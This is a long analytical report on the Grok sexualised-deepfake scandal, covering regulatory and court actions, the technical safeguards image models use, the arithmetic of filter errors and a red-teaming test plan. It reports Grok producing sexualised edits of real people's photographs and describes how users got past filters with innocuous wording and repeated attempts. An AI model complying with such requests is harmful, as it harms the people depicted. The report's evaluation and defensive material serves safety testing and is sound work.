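On 7 May, the Paris prosecutor passed the case to investigating judges. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI and X Corp., under formal investigation. French judges give a suspect that status when they see serious evidence. It isn't a conviction and doesn't mean there will be a trial. If a suspect ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing the suspect under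 formal investigation.

The judges don't seem to have taken that step with Musk by late August. Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for it in a book due out on 2 September.

French prosecutors also suspect that Musk encouraged the deepfakes controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March article in Le Monde that Vergnolle cites. If prosecutors proved this, it would undermine xAI's claim that malicious users surprised it. Musk's bikini jokes show that he enjoyed the trend, but prosecutors would need much better evidence to prove that he planned to raise X's value.

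### California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation and then demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes (Law360, 2026). The demand is a warning, and the state would have to go to court to get penalties. It isn't known to have done so over Grok.

The Star reported on 24 April that California's investigation was still open, along with others in Britain, Canada and Brazil. SpaceX, by then the parent of both companies, had warned that it might lose access to some markets because of these inquiries, although firms preparing to sell shares have good reason to list every risk they can think of.

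### Virginia and Oregon sue over what the companies promised

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits under state consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026, Virginia in Richmond and Oregon in Multnomah County. Rankin reports that Virginia's central claim is that the companies misrepresented their safeguards against harmful sexual images.

The state calls the January announcements "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make sexualised pictures of real people in the standalone app and on the website. It also alleges that the companies were slow to act when users openly shared ways around the limits.

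Virginia was clever to build its case on X's announcement, because that was the company's own statement and the state can compare it with what Grok went on to do. A claim about the pictures themselves would invite xAI to answer that its users made them. The companies' best defence may be the announcement's exact wording, since its worldwide rule applied only to the @Grok account. Virginia would then have to show that ordinary consumers took the announcement to mean more than that.

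Both complaints draw heavily on news reports, which Virginia and Oregon will need to support with admissible evidence. Reporters' tests are a good start because the reporters can describe what they asked for and what they got. Internal records would be better, and the states can demand them through their lawsuits.

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be proved at trial. It is also asking the court to prohibit further violations and make the companies give up any money they made from past ones. Oregon's requests are similar.

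The size of any penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. The total would be almost nothing if the court counted only a single misleading announcement, but $350 million if it counted 140,000 violations.

The company's statement to the Associated Press condemned such images and called for prosecuting people who try to make them "to the fullest extent of the law". This answers the accusation that it tolerated abusers, but not the one that it misdescribed its safeguards. Libnanews reported that SpaceX had already told investors that it received a notice from Virginia in October about its promises on Grok, so the lawsuits can't have been a complete surprise.

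### People shown in the images sue, and xAI sues users

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexually explicit pictures of herself. She alleged that the company had "chosen to willfully turn a blind eye and even celebrate" this kind of exploitation, according to Law360. A victim can sue without waiting for a regulator, but she has to pay for lawyers and describe the images in a public case. St. Clair had money and public attention that most of the women in those threads lack.

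The city of Baltimore has also sued. Eastern Eye's *SpaceX IPO ahead; Elon Musk all set to turn trillionaire* reports that SpaceX's filing for its stock market debut mentioned several lawsuits over sexualised deepfakes of real women and girls. Vergnolle cites an accusation, reported in September, that Grok's developer trained the model on CSAM. If the accusation is true, the company handled illegal pictures of children before any user asked for one, but no court is known to have confirmed it.

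As of August, SpaceX had set aside more than $350 million for litigation costs it considered probable, according to Swift (2026), *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*. That sum covers privacy, patent and other disputes as well as those over Grok's images, so it isn't an estimate of what the images alone will cost. Setting money aside is also not an admission of liability.

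xAI has gone to court as well. It sued a user in July 2026, and by November SpaceX was suing at least two people over CSAM, as NDTV reported. Such suits may scare some offenders, and somebody who makes sexual pictures of children deserves to be pursued.

But suing users doesn't remove the company's own responsibility under the Canadian findings, and it would be a slow way to deal with the problem. AI Forensics' sample of 20,000 Grok images, only some of them abusive, came from 8,500 users.

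### Why the law took longer than the January restrictions

xAI introduced its first restrictions 11 days after the companies say they became aware of the abuse, and X announced the wider block after 17 days. The Canadian findings came after 165 days. Virginia and Oregon sued after 330, and the European Commission still hadn't decided after 340.

Most of the difference comes from what each side must do before acting. xAI can change its own software without proving anything, and if a filter blocks too much, it can loosen the filter the next day. A regulator that imposes a fine has to explain which duty the company broke and defend the decision in court if the company appeals.

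Ofcom spent about nine months collecting and analysing evidence. If it now finds reasonable grounds to think that X broke the law, it must send the company a provisional view and consider the reply before making a final decision. These steps protect companies from a regulator's mistakes, but they also mean that a fine could easily come more than a year after the images appeared.

Canada's investigation was the quickest of these to finish, partly because the Commissioner treated the matter as urgent and combined the complaints against the two companies in one report. He didn't have to establish how many images existed, and the companies didn't deny that some did. He also had no power to impose a penalty, which made the investigation one of the weakest but meant he could finish without setting one.

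Lawsuits take time because the companies can ask the judge to dismiss the claims, and if that fails, the two sides exchange evidence before any trial. Virginia and Oregon also started late. Part of their case concerns what X announced in January and whether Grok kept making the pictures afterwards, so they couldn't have brought that part when the scandal began.

The cases may have influenced companies well before being resolved. Ofcom's first deadline probably helped bring about the paywall within days, long before the regulator could have fined anyone. Companies react to the penalties they expect, so a threat can work immediately even if the penalty takes years. That lasts only while companies believe the penalty will come, so the outcomes of these investigations still matter even though the surge of public images subsided in January.

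## Which technical controls were available, and what do they cost?

OpenAI was running most of the controls that could have limited Grok's sexual edits by March 2025, nine months before Grok's "Edit Image" button appeared. OpenAI described them that month in its safety document for GPT-4o image generation. They included checks on the request, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture, and a ban on editing realistic photographs of children. Such controls let some abuse through, as WIRED's bikini edits showed, and block some harmless requests.

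The table compares the controls three developers say they use. The newest OpenAI source is the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. The Google column relies mainly on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which lists methods but doesn't report how well they work. The xAI column relies mainly on what the company told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. "Not listed" means only that these documents don't mention the control.

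| Control | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Yes, including for explicit material | Yes | Not listed |
| Checking the instruction | Yes | Safety filters, no details | Yes, with better detection of undressing requests by June 2026 |
| Checking the uploaded photograph | Yes, including for apparent minors | Safety filters, no details | Input filters, with better detection of minors by June 2026 |
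| Checking the finished picture | Yes | Safety filters, no details | Yes |
| Comparing photograph and result for lost clothing | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Refusing a whole class of edits | Realistic photographs of children (GPT-4o at launch); Sora 2 restricted uploads showing realistic people | Not listed | Real people in revealing clothing, from January 2026 |
| Account limits or bans | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
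| Matching known CSAM | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Marking outputs as synthetic | C2PA metadata and SynthID watermark | SynthID watermark | Policy bans removing marks |

### Taking nudity out of the model

A developer can run a classifier over the training pictures and remove the explicit ones, so that the model learns little about drawing naked bodies. This doesn't stop the model from drawing people in bikinis, which Grok's users requested most, because it can learn those from clothing catalogues. A model trained on some nudity and many pictures of children may also combine the two.

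Developers could instead remove images of children from the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested this using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. When the filter missed even a small percentage of child images, some prompting strategies still produced the stand-in with only a few more queries than an unfiltered model needed. Filtering also made the model worse at drawing children, which hurts legitimate uses such as illustrating school textbooks.

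Concept erasure alters a model after training so that it stops drawing a chosen thing. The published results look good, but the way researchers count nudity makes them hard to interpret. In *ScaleErasure* (2026), a detector called NudeNet found 1,042 exposed body parts in pictures from the unaltered model and 182 after erasure, of which 116 were armpits and bellies. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also counts exposed feet as nudity.

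A drop in total detections can hide a failure to reduce nudity. With UCE, a rival method in the *ScaleErasure* comparison, total detections fell from 1,042 to 646, but detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303. The total fell because the model showed fewer armpits, which are also counted, while nudity did not decrease. *VisualErase* (2026) counts a picture only if it shows recognisable explicit anatomy, and reports that using a detector alone gives substantially different results.

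Erasure can also make other pictures worse. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) presents a mild and a strong version of its method. The strong version cut detections from 1,234 to 180, compared with 224 for the mild one, but its score on FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, worsened from 27.33 to 29.64. That loss of quality is worth accepting only if the extra detections it removed were of nudity rather than armpits.

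Erasing a concept from a text-to-image model doesn't necessarily protect an image-editing model. *ACE* (2025) tested protection against nudity edits on 200 generated pictures of men and women, and only three of the methods it compared could be transferred to the editing model.

### Checking the instruction

A text classifier that checks prompts is cheap because it can refuse a request before the company pays to generate an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how many violations such a classifier catches. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts it had designed to break its rules, and an AI grader judged that 685 of the images broke them. The classifier would have caught 77.2% of those 685. In the model's slower "thinking" mode, which produced fewer violating images, it would have caught only 47.8% of the violating images.

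People can get around filters by describing an abusive edit in ordinary words. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that some filters react more to particular words than to meaning. In its tests, two harmful instructions had identical scores on a moderation tool, yet OpenAI's GPT editor refused one every time and carried out the other in a third of cases.

One study paired each of 660 pictures with the same nine instructions and sent all 5,940 combinations to four editing systems. Google's Gemini blocked 87.1% of the edits with harmful instructions, and GPT blocked 81.6%. The picture barely affected these decisions. When the instruction was harmful, Gemini allowed 13.1% of edits to safe pictures and 12.7% of edits to unsafe ones. The instructions were general and the pictures came from eleven risk categories, such as hate, violence and spam, so these rates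 don't show how often either system would edit a picture to undress someone.

### Checking the uploaded photograph

Software can detect people in photographs fairly reliably. OpenAI tested its classifier for GPT-4o on nearly 4,000 images, and it detected 99% of the realistic people. But software can't determine whether a person exists, because a good synthetic portrait also looks like a photograph. A company that wants to protect real people therefore has to treat every realistic person as real.

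Age is harder to judge. The same classifier found 97% of the realistic children, missing about 33 out of 1,113, but one in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else, in some cases a younger-looking adult. OpenAI deliberately tuned it to count doubtful cases as children, so some adults in their twenties would have been unable to edit their own photographs. The same tuning would have had a useful side effect on Grok, presumably blocking edits of some of the women in AI Forensics' sample, whose median apparent age was 22.5.

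Checking the photograph and the instruction together is more promising than checking each separately, because neither a holiday photograph nor a request for a swimsuit is suspicious by itself. OpenAI says its Images 2.5 system does this to find malicious edits. The context check that xAI was testing by June 2026 may work similarly.

### Checking the finished picture

A check on the output works however the user phrased the request. In the Images 2.0 test, OpenAI's image check caught 87.3% of the 685 violating pictures, and the image and prompt checks together caught 96.1%. Together they missed 27 pictures, compared with about 20 if the two checks had failed independently, so some pictures were hard for both.

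In the sexual category, OpenAI's system showed a violating picture for 0.52% of hostile prompts with Images 2.5, compared with 2.07% with Images 2.0. These percentages fit a test of 193 prompts, which would mean one violating picture with Images 2.5 and four with Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant.

Simpler detectors miss much more. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on images chosen because the nudity was easy to recognise. The detector missed 21.06% of one set of real images and 11.94% of the generated ones. Checking outputs also costs more than checking text, because the company has already paid to generate any image it blocks.

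There is one independent sign that Google's filters work on the most explicit content. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) abandoned half of its plan for a test set, which was to turn safe pictures into harmful ones, because Google's Nano Banana editor wouldn't produce explicit material.

Swimwear is harder for an output check to judge, because the same bikini picture can be an advertisement or an act of abuse. Software could help by comparing the exposed skin in the original and edited pictures and refusing the edit if the amount has increased. Detectors that record bellies and armpits would be useful for this comparison, although they are misleading as a measure of nudity. The check would allow a woman to brighten her own beach photograph but stop a man from putting a clothed colleague in a bikini.

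None of the three companies lists this comparison, and no accuracy figure for it seems to be public. The comparison would wrongly block an edit that takes a coat off a mannequin-like figure in a fashion sketch. It would also miss sexual poses and humiliating scenes in which the person stays dressed, like those Reuters reporters got from Grok in January, so a company would still need the ordinary output check.

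### Refusing a whole class of edits

An image-editing tool can refuse any edit to an uploaded photograph of a person that would sexualise them or reveal more of their body. Under this rule, the tool would refuse doubtful requests and allow only clearly harmless ones, whereas Grok's published instructions were to assume good intent.

Broad rules are easier to automate than narrow ones. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it restricted all uploads of images showing a realistic person, a rule that software can apply well because it only has to detect a person. In an image editor, the same rule would prevent haircut previews, passport photographs and the removal of strangers from wedding pictures. OpenAI dropped its earlier block on faces in DALL-E 2 after users asked it to.

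A rule against sexual and revealing edits would still allow nearly all of these uses. It depends on the less reliable checks described above, so some abuse would still get through. But it was available to xAI from the start, and X announced a version of it for @Grok on 14 January 2026.

### Accounts, hashes and labels

Limits on accounts matter because users can try again. If a system misses 3.9% of abusive requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 33% chance of getting at least one picture:

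$$1 - (1-0.039)^{10} \approx 0.33$$

Suspending an account after two or three refusals sharply cuts the chance that a user will get a prohibited image by trying repeatedly. The company has to keep records of what people asked for, which for an image editor means holding sensitive photographs and requests from many people who did nothing wrong. It will also suspend some of them by mistake.

Hash matching makes few mistakes of this kind because it looks only for known CSAM. OpenAI checks every upload with Safer, a tool from the charity Thorn. It rejects confirmed matches, reports them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and bans the account. OpenAI also runs a Thorn classifier to look for CSAM that isn't already known.

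Once a fake exists, a company can remove it on request. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* describes a process open to anyone shown in an intimate picture, including a synthetic one. The person has to know about the picture first, which is unlikely if it is in a stranger's private chat.

Marking pictures as synthetic places almost no burden on users. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and has added SynthID, an invisible watermark made by Google. Google DeepMind puts SynthID in all the images its tool produces. xAI's acceptable use policy forbids users to remove or alter such marks. The marks can help an investigator trace a picture or a school establish that it is fake. They wouldn't have helped much on X, where women were humiliated even though everyone could see that the pictures of them came from an account called @Grok.

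### What a filter does to a million requests

Every classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and the number of each depends on how many requests are abusive. For $N$ requests, of which a share $s$ are abusive, a filter with miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $f$ gives

$$\text{missed} = N\,s\,m \qquad \text{wrongly blocked} = N\,(1-s)\,f$$

The miss rate in the Images 2.0 test was 3.9%. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's filters on text prompts resembling real use, they refused 0.4% of acceptable requests. If 1% of a million requests are abusive, a filter with both rates would miss 390 of the 10,000 abusive requests and wrongly block 3,960 of the 990,000 harmless ones.

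| Assumed share of abusive requests | Abusive images missed | Harmless edits wrongly blocked | Share of all blocked requests that were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 3,996 | 81% |
| 1% | 390 | 3,960 | 29% |
| 50% | 19,500 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

When abusive requests are rare, most of the people the filter blocks are innocent, so staff who read the complaints can come to think it is a bad filter. During a surge, nearly everyone it blocks is trying to make abusive images. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of @Grok's pictures around the New Year. Not all of those pictures were abusive, but that week was closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

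Both rates are OpenAI's own figures, and they come from different versions of its system and from different tests. The miss rate covers prompts designed to be difficult. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini blocked 3.6% of harmless edits to everyday photographs. At that rate, the 1% case would produce 35,640 wrongly blocked edits instead of 3,960. Even the 3.9% miss rate would have let through about 117,000 of 3 million pictures.

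Making a filter stricter reduces violating output but causes more wrongful refusals. OpenAI measured this for erotic content in GPT-4o, using 364 conversations based on attempts to get around its safeguards. With filters alone, violating output appeared in 2.9% of cases and the system wrongly refused 8.8% of acceptable requests. When the chatbot could also refuse, violating output fell to 2.1% and wrongful refusals rose to 11.6%.

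If 1% of a million requests were abusive, the extra refusals would prevent 80 abusive images and block another 27,720 harmless edits, or about 350 for each image prevented. This is only a rough illustration, because the difference in violating output is three conversations at most and the acceptable requests in that test were unusually close to being violations. In OpenAI's test with realistic prompts, adding the chatbot's refusals raised the rate of wrongful refusals only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

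Even a ratio of 350 to one may be acceptable, because someone whose edit fails loses a minute and can use other software, while the woman in a fake nude may lose her job or her sense of safety.

### Swimwear, medicine, art and people's own photographs

The wrongly blocked edits wouldn't be spread evenly. They would fall mostly on people with an honest reason to show skin.

Clothing shops are the largest group. Google's card lists virtual try-on, which shows a person in clothes they aren't wearing, among the editing tasks it tests, so swapping clothes is an intended use of the product. A swimwear shop needs the same edit that X users requested. A separate service for businesses that can show they have contracts with their fashion models is the sensible answer. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, Google already treats business customers differently,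 giving them built-in filters and telling them to test Imagen in their own setting. Small sellers would have more trouble qualifying than large ones.

Medical images raise the same difficulty, with more at stake. A surgeon may want to show a patient the likely result of breast reconstruction, but an output check for nudity will block the image. Developers of public chatbots can reasonably leave this use to specialist software in clinics, which already have the patient's written agreement.

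A control that compares the original and edited pictures would allow someone to repair a scratched photograph of a Renaissance nude, because the edit doesn't undress anyone. A nudity detector would block it. Artists who make nudes of invented people can work from text instead of uploading a photograph.

The hardest case is a person editing their own photograph. A woman trying on a bikini virtually can send the same picture and request as a man who has copied her photograph from Instagram. The company needs to know who is asking before it can allow her request and refuse his.

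### Why software can't see consent

A photograph doesn't record what the person in it consented to. Smiling for the camera shows at most that the person agreed to be photographed.

No improvement in image recognition will solve this. A filter that sees only the photograph $y$ and the instruction $c$ has to give the same answer whenever both are the same. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the people who send that pair have consent. The filter can allow them all or refuse them all, so its error rate for that pair is at least

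$$\min(q,\,1-q)$$

If the person depicted has consented in three in ten requests, the most accurate filter that uses only the picture would refuse every request and be wrong 30% of the time. To do better, a filter needs information from outside the picture.

A working consent check would require the company to identify the person in the photograph and confirm that they are an adult. The company would also have to verify that the permission comes from that person, probably by matching a live video of their face. It would need a record of which edits they allow, who may make them and who may see the results, and a way for them to withdraw permission later. For a group photograph, it would need all of this for everyone pictured.

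Sora 2's cameo feature comes closest, but the misuse of Katie Notopoulos's cameo shows why the record has to state which kinds of edit are allowed as well as who may make them.

Such a system would also intrude on privacy. To recognise people who have never used the service, the company would need a database of their faces, collected without their consent, which might be worse than the problem. A narrower version avoids this by letting users verify only themselves and edit only photographs that match their own face. It would still fail for twins, or when an abusive partner forces someone to pass the check.

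The Privacy Commissioner of Canada had earlier told pornography sites to confirm that everyone shown in an upload had consented to it. He also noticed that xAI's and X's terms didn't seem to forbid sexual deepfakes made with consent. A company that doesn't check for consent has to refuse these deepfakes too. This affects adults who want sexual pictures of themselves from a general-purpose chatbot, a small group with other options.

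### When anyone can download the model

All the checks outside the model disappear when someone runs it on their own computer. Yang and colleagues tested this with an image editor from the Chinese company Alibaba, using both Alibaba's hosted service and a downloaded copy of the open model it is built on. The hosted version blocked only 7.2% of edits with harmful instructions, and the downloaded version blocked none of the 5,940 requests.

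Changes inside the model last longer, but people can still undo them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* found that even perfect concept filtering gives no protection once people can download a model, because they can train the missing concept back in.

Controls on Grok can reduce abuse even though some determined abusers would surely use an open editor instead. Most of the people who joined the trend probably wouldn't have set up a model at home. Doing so takes a suitable computer and some patience, and the result doesn't appear under the victim's own post. In Genevieve Oh's count, @Grok produced far more undressing pictures per hour than the leading specialist websites, although those sites were already available to anyone who looked for them.

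People have few defences against someone who wants to turn their photographs into sexual images. *BODYBENCH* (2026) tests one of them, protective alterations to a photograph that are meant to spoil later attempts to change or remove the clothes. Even if these alterations work well, people have to apply them before posting a picture, and they can't protect copies that are already online.

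## What could testing before launch have caught?

A few plainly worded requests on each access point would probably have shown xAI, well before the "Edit Image" button appeared, that Grok undressed people in photographs. AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough, and five tests almost always expose a system that complies most of the time. But a small test couldn't have predicted the New Year trend or found every wording that gets past a filter.

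Developers call this kind of testing red-teaming. Testers try to make a system produce what it should refuse, usually before release, so that the developer can fix faults before the public finds them.

### What xAI and X Corp. assessed on paper

Both companies wrote privacy impact assessments, which describe how a business will use people's information and what could go wrong. X Corp.'s assessment covered Aurora, but the company didn't add Aurora's successor, Grok Imagine, until March 2026, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. That was about eight months after Grok Imagine's launch and more than two months after the flood of images began.

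xAI's assessment dealt with Grok in general and left out @Grok. In it, xAI acknowledged that somebody could use the chatbot to make photorealistic pictures for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk because it already had safeguards. That rating was only as good as the safeguards, and the Commissioner mentions no test of them. X Corp. told him it had also carried out a security assessment when it built Grok into X, which may have been about something else entirely, such as hacking.

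The Commissioner wrote that "forethought and anticipation" could have produced a less intrusive editor, which comes close to saying that the abuse was foreseeable. He also faulted the companies for overlooking the chance that many users would ask for sexual deepfakes. That criticism seems fair, given the press reports since May 2025.

Vergnolle found that X left Grok out of its annual risk reports under EU law and played down the danger to children in those reports. One report calls CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classes its spread on the platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle writes that X also treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. Those measures don't protect a child who has no account but appears in a holiday photo their mother posts.

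In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires a platform to reassess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to its service. Putting an edit button on everyone's pictures looks like a significant change, although X could argue that the button only opened a website run by xAI. Ofcom is still deciding whether X complied with its duties.

### Allegations from inside xAI

Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. The staffing figure is second-hand, and other employees may also have worked on safety. If the figure is accurate, the team was far too small to monitor what users were making, but it could still have tested Grok with a few hundred requests before each launch.

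Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety, before a presentation he planned to give its leaders on the subject. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he sued in a California state court and claims he had repeatedly complained to supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety. No court is known to have ruled on his claims.

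The edit button arrived about three months later, which is suggestive, but the warnings described in eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) concern discrimination and information about weapons. Kim could win his case without showing that anyone had warned xAI about undressing. xAI workers told Business Insider that same month that users were asking for AI-generated CSAM. Their accounts are more relevant, though also unproven.

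### A test plan for an editor of real people's photographs

By Christmas 2025, users could access Grok's editor in five ways: @Grok, the chatbot inside X, the app, the website and the "Edit Image" button. A feasible test would cover all five.

| Part of the test | Requests on each route | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 20 plainly worded abusive requests | A missing rule, or a route that skips the filters |
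| Main test | 300: five kinds of abusive request, 12 photographs, five attempts at each combination | Weaker protection for one kind of request or one group of people |
| Harmless edits | 60 ordinary requests, including lawful ones that show skin | Filters that refuse too much |

#### The requests

The five kinds of request in the main test should match abuse that has happened elsewhere. Testers would ask for more revealing clothes, for the removal of clothes, and for sexual or humiliating scenes in which the person stays dressed. In other requests, they would state outright that the person hasn't agreed, or disguise the purpose with ordinary words. xAI blamed disguised requests for the failures in December. A developer should keep its list of such wordings private, because publishing it would give abusers instructions.

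Direct requests are worth sending, even though they seem too obvious to work. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers directly asked 155 face-swap services for nude images, and 70% complied. The paper comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks.

xAI also had a better source of test cases than its staff's imagination. @Grok had been receiving real editing requests for about eight months, so the company could have drawn a sample of them and checked what the new button would do with each.

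#### The people in the photographs

Companies can test with photographs of adult volunteers who agree in writing to particular edits, after learning who will see the results and when the company will delete them. Volunteers should be able to withdraw. Reuters' reporters used photographs of themselves and one another in January 2026, so a company can arrange this too. The group should include people with a range of body types and skin colours. It should also include men, because The Verge's reporter found that Grok still undressed him after the January restrictions. Everyone should look well over 18, since a sexualised picture of a volunteer who looks 17 could be illegal.

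Testers can use AI-generated faces instead of photos of volunteers, and AI Forensics used one to test the editors on Hugging Face. However, these faces can resemble real people. Mai and colleagues cite research in which software matched synthetic faces to real people in the training data, although human reviewers judged some of the matches wrong. Testers can run the same comparison and discard any face with a close match.

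#### The routes

Testing the model by itself isn't enough, because a filter on one route to the model may be missing from another, as happened in January. @Grok posts its results in public, so xAI would need to test it on a closed copy of X where only testers can see its replies.

Companies also have to test more than once. Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from an industry group that works against online child abuse, notes that companies may repeat red-teaming when a model, its features or its integrations materially change. The "Edit Image" button changed the features and the integration with X, although it added no new model.

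The tests total 1,900 requests. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each result would finish in under six hours, and a second reviewer could check the doubtful ones. Software can send the repeated requests, but people should write the indirect ones. The Technology Coalition notes that automated tests cover more cases, while human testers are better at finding new kinds of attack.

#### The rule that blocks release

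The company should write down its release rule before anyone sees the results, since people under pressure to launch will excuse almost any failure. A reasonable rule would block the launch if even one request in the quick check succeeds, if any result shows nudity, or if more than four of the 1,500 requests in the main test produce a sexualised picture. It would also keep a route closed if the failures cluster there.

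The test allows four failures because a zero-failure rule would usually block even a system that rarely fails. In a test this large, a system that fails once in 1,000 hostile requests would break a zero-failure rule 78% of the time. With four failures allowed, it passes 98% of the time, while a system that fails once in 100 requests passes less than 0.1% of the time. The company should still fix every failure it finds.

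OpenAI's Images 2.5 might not pass. At its reported failure rate of 0.52% on hostile sexual prompts, it would break the four-failure rule about nine times in ten. The comparison is harsh, because OpenAI designed those prompts to be difficult and many of the requests in this plan are easier. A company could defend a looser limit for the hardest prompts if it set the limit in advance.

### How much can a small test show?

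Suppose a system complies with a share $p$ of abusive requests. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance that $n$ tests all miss the fault is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.8$ and five tests, this is $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, or about 3 in 10,000. The 80% is close to the compliance rate Reuters measured on Grok in mid-January. Nobody published one for December, but Grok was probably no stricter before the restrictions than after them.

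| True failure rate | Chance that 5 tests find it | Chance that 300 tests find it | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Abusive images per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.97% | Almost 100% | 2 | 800,000 |
| 10% | 41% | Almost 100% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 95% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 26% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 3% | 29,956 | 100 |

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a test with no failures. For 300 tests at the usual 95% level, that rate solves $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$, which gives $p \approx 0.0099$, or just under 1%. For $n$ tests without a failure, it is approximately $3/n$. So a company can run 300 tests, find no failures, and still release an editor that makes nearly 10,000 abusive images per million attempts.

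A million attempts isn't many for a popular tool. OpenAI says people create more than 3 billion images a week with its image models, though The Next Web notes that nobody has independently audited that figure. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one in 10,000 of those images came from an abusive request, that would be 300,000 attempts a week, and a 1% failure rate would produce 3,000 abusive images a week.

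#### Repeated tests tell you less than new ones

Five attempts with the same photograph and wording aren't fully independent, because a filter that blocks one attempt will probably block the rest. Statisticians correct for this by working out an effective number of tests:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts at each combination and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With 300 tests, made up of five attempts at each of 60 combinations, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of tests is 100. Finding no failures would rule out failure rates above about 3%, not 1%. Repeats are still useful because users try again, and a request that doesn't work at first may work on the third try.

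A bigger problem is that none of these formulas covers requests the testers never thought of. If 300 blunt requests all fail, the company still doesn't know whether requests worded differently would succeed. xAI and X Corp. say abusers got through with innocuous words. If that were the only way they got through, a test that used only blunt wording could have found no problems.

#### What testing finds and what only monitoring finds

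A small test can find the faults that mattered most on Grok, because they are design faults that recur across requests. Twenty requests would very probably show that an editor has no working rule against bikini edits of strangers, or that a rule on one route to the editor doesn't apply on another. If the testers include the case, the requests would also show that a chatbot keeps complying after the user says the person pictured hasn't consented.

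Monitoring after release has to find rare failures, including those that occur less than about once in 1,000 attempts, and wordings that users invent later. It is also how a company can notice several accounts targeting the same woman, because each request looks ordinary by itself. Targets also change over time. One study of the forum 4chan, cited by Mai and colleagues, found that people who weren't celebrities made up 55.8% of nudification targets, up from 4.7% in earlier research. A test set built around film stars would not have covered most of those targets.

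### What OpenAI and Google publish about their tests

When OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with hostile sexual prompts, the system blocked 89.1% of them and produced harmless pictures for 10.4%. Across all categories, 77% of prompts led to harmless pictures. Safety therefore depends far more on blocking for sexual requests than for other requests. That is a good reason to test each route to the model, since one that skips the filters would probably fail badly.

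The remaining 0.52% was apparently a single picture, which, by the same method as above, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to a fixed set of prompts.

OpenAI doesn't report how often the tool makes sexual edits to real people's photographs, such as putting a classmate in a bikini. It groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards, and 1.64% of prompts in that category produced a violating picture. OpenAI has since published a safety document for Images 2.6, according to its *Deployment safety* page.

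Google's safety document for Gemini 3 Pro Image and xAI's for Grok 4.1 give no failure rates for sexual images, so OpenAI's numbers can't be compared with theirs.

Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake even if all three published them. Technology Coalition gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which would be a terrible result in 1,000 attempts but very few in 10 million. A company that tests harder will also find more failures, and critics who punish it for publishing them discourage the others from publishing theirs.

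Written safety guidance doesn't guarantee that a company's own product will block misuse. In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI tells outside developers to consider misuse "from the earliest possible stage" and names image editing as a feature that needs particular care. WIRED's reporters still got bikini edits from ChatGPT in December 2025. Either OpenAI's tests had missed such requests or the company had decided to tolerate them.

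### Why developers can't simply test for CSAM

A company that tests whether its model refuses to make sexual pictures of children risks committing a crime if the model complies. Red-teaming with child sexual abuse material, "even simulated", is illegal in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). OpenAI wants governments to protect responsible testers by law and has supported a New York bill that would do so.

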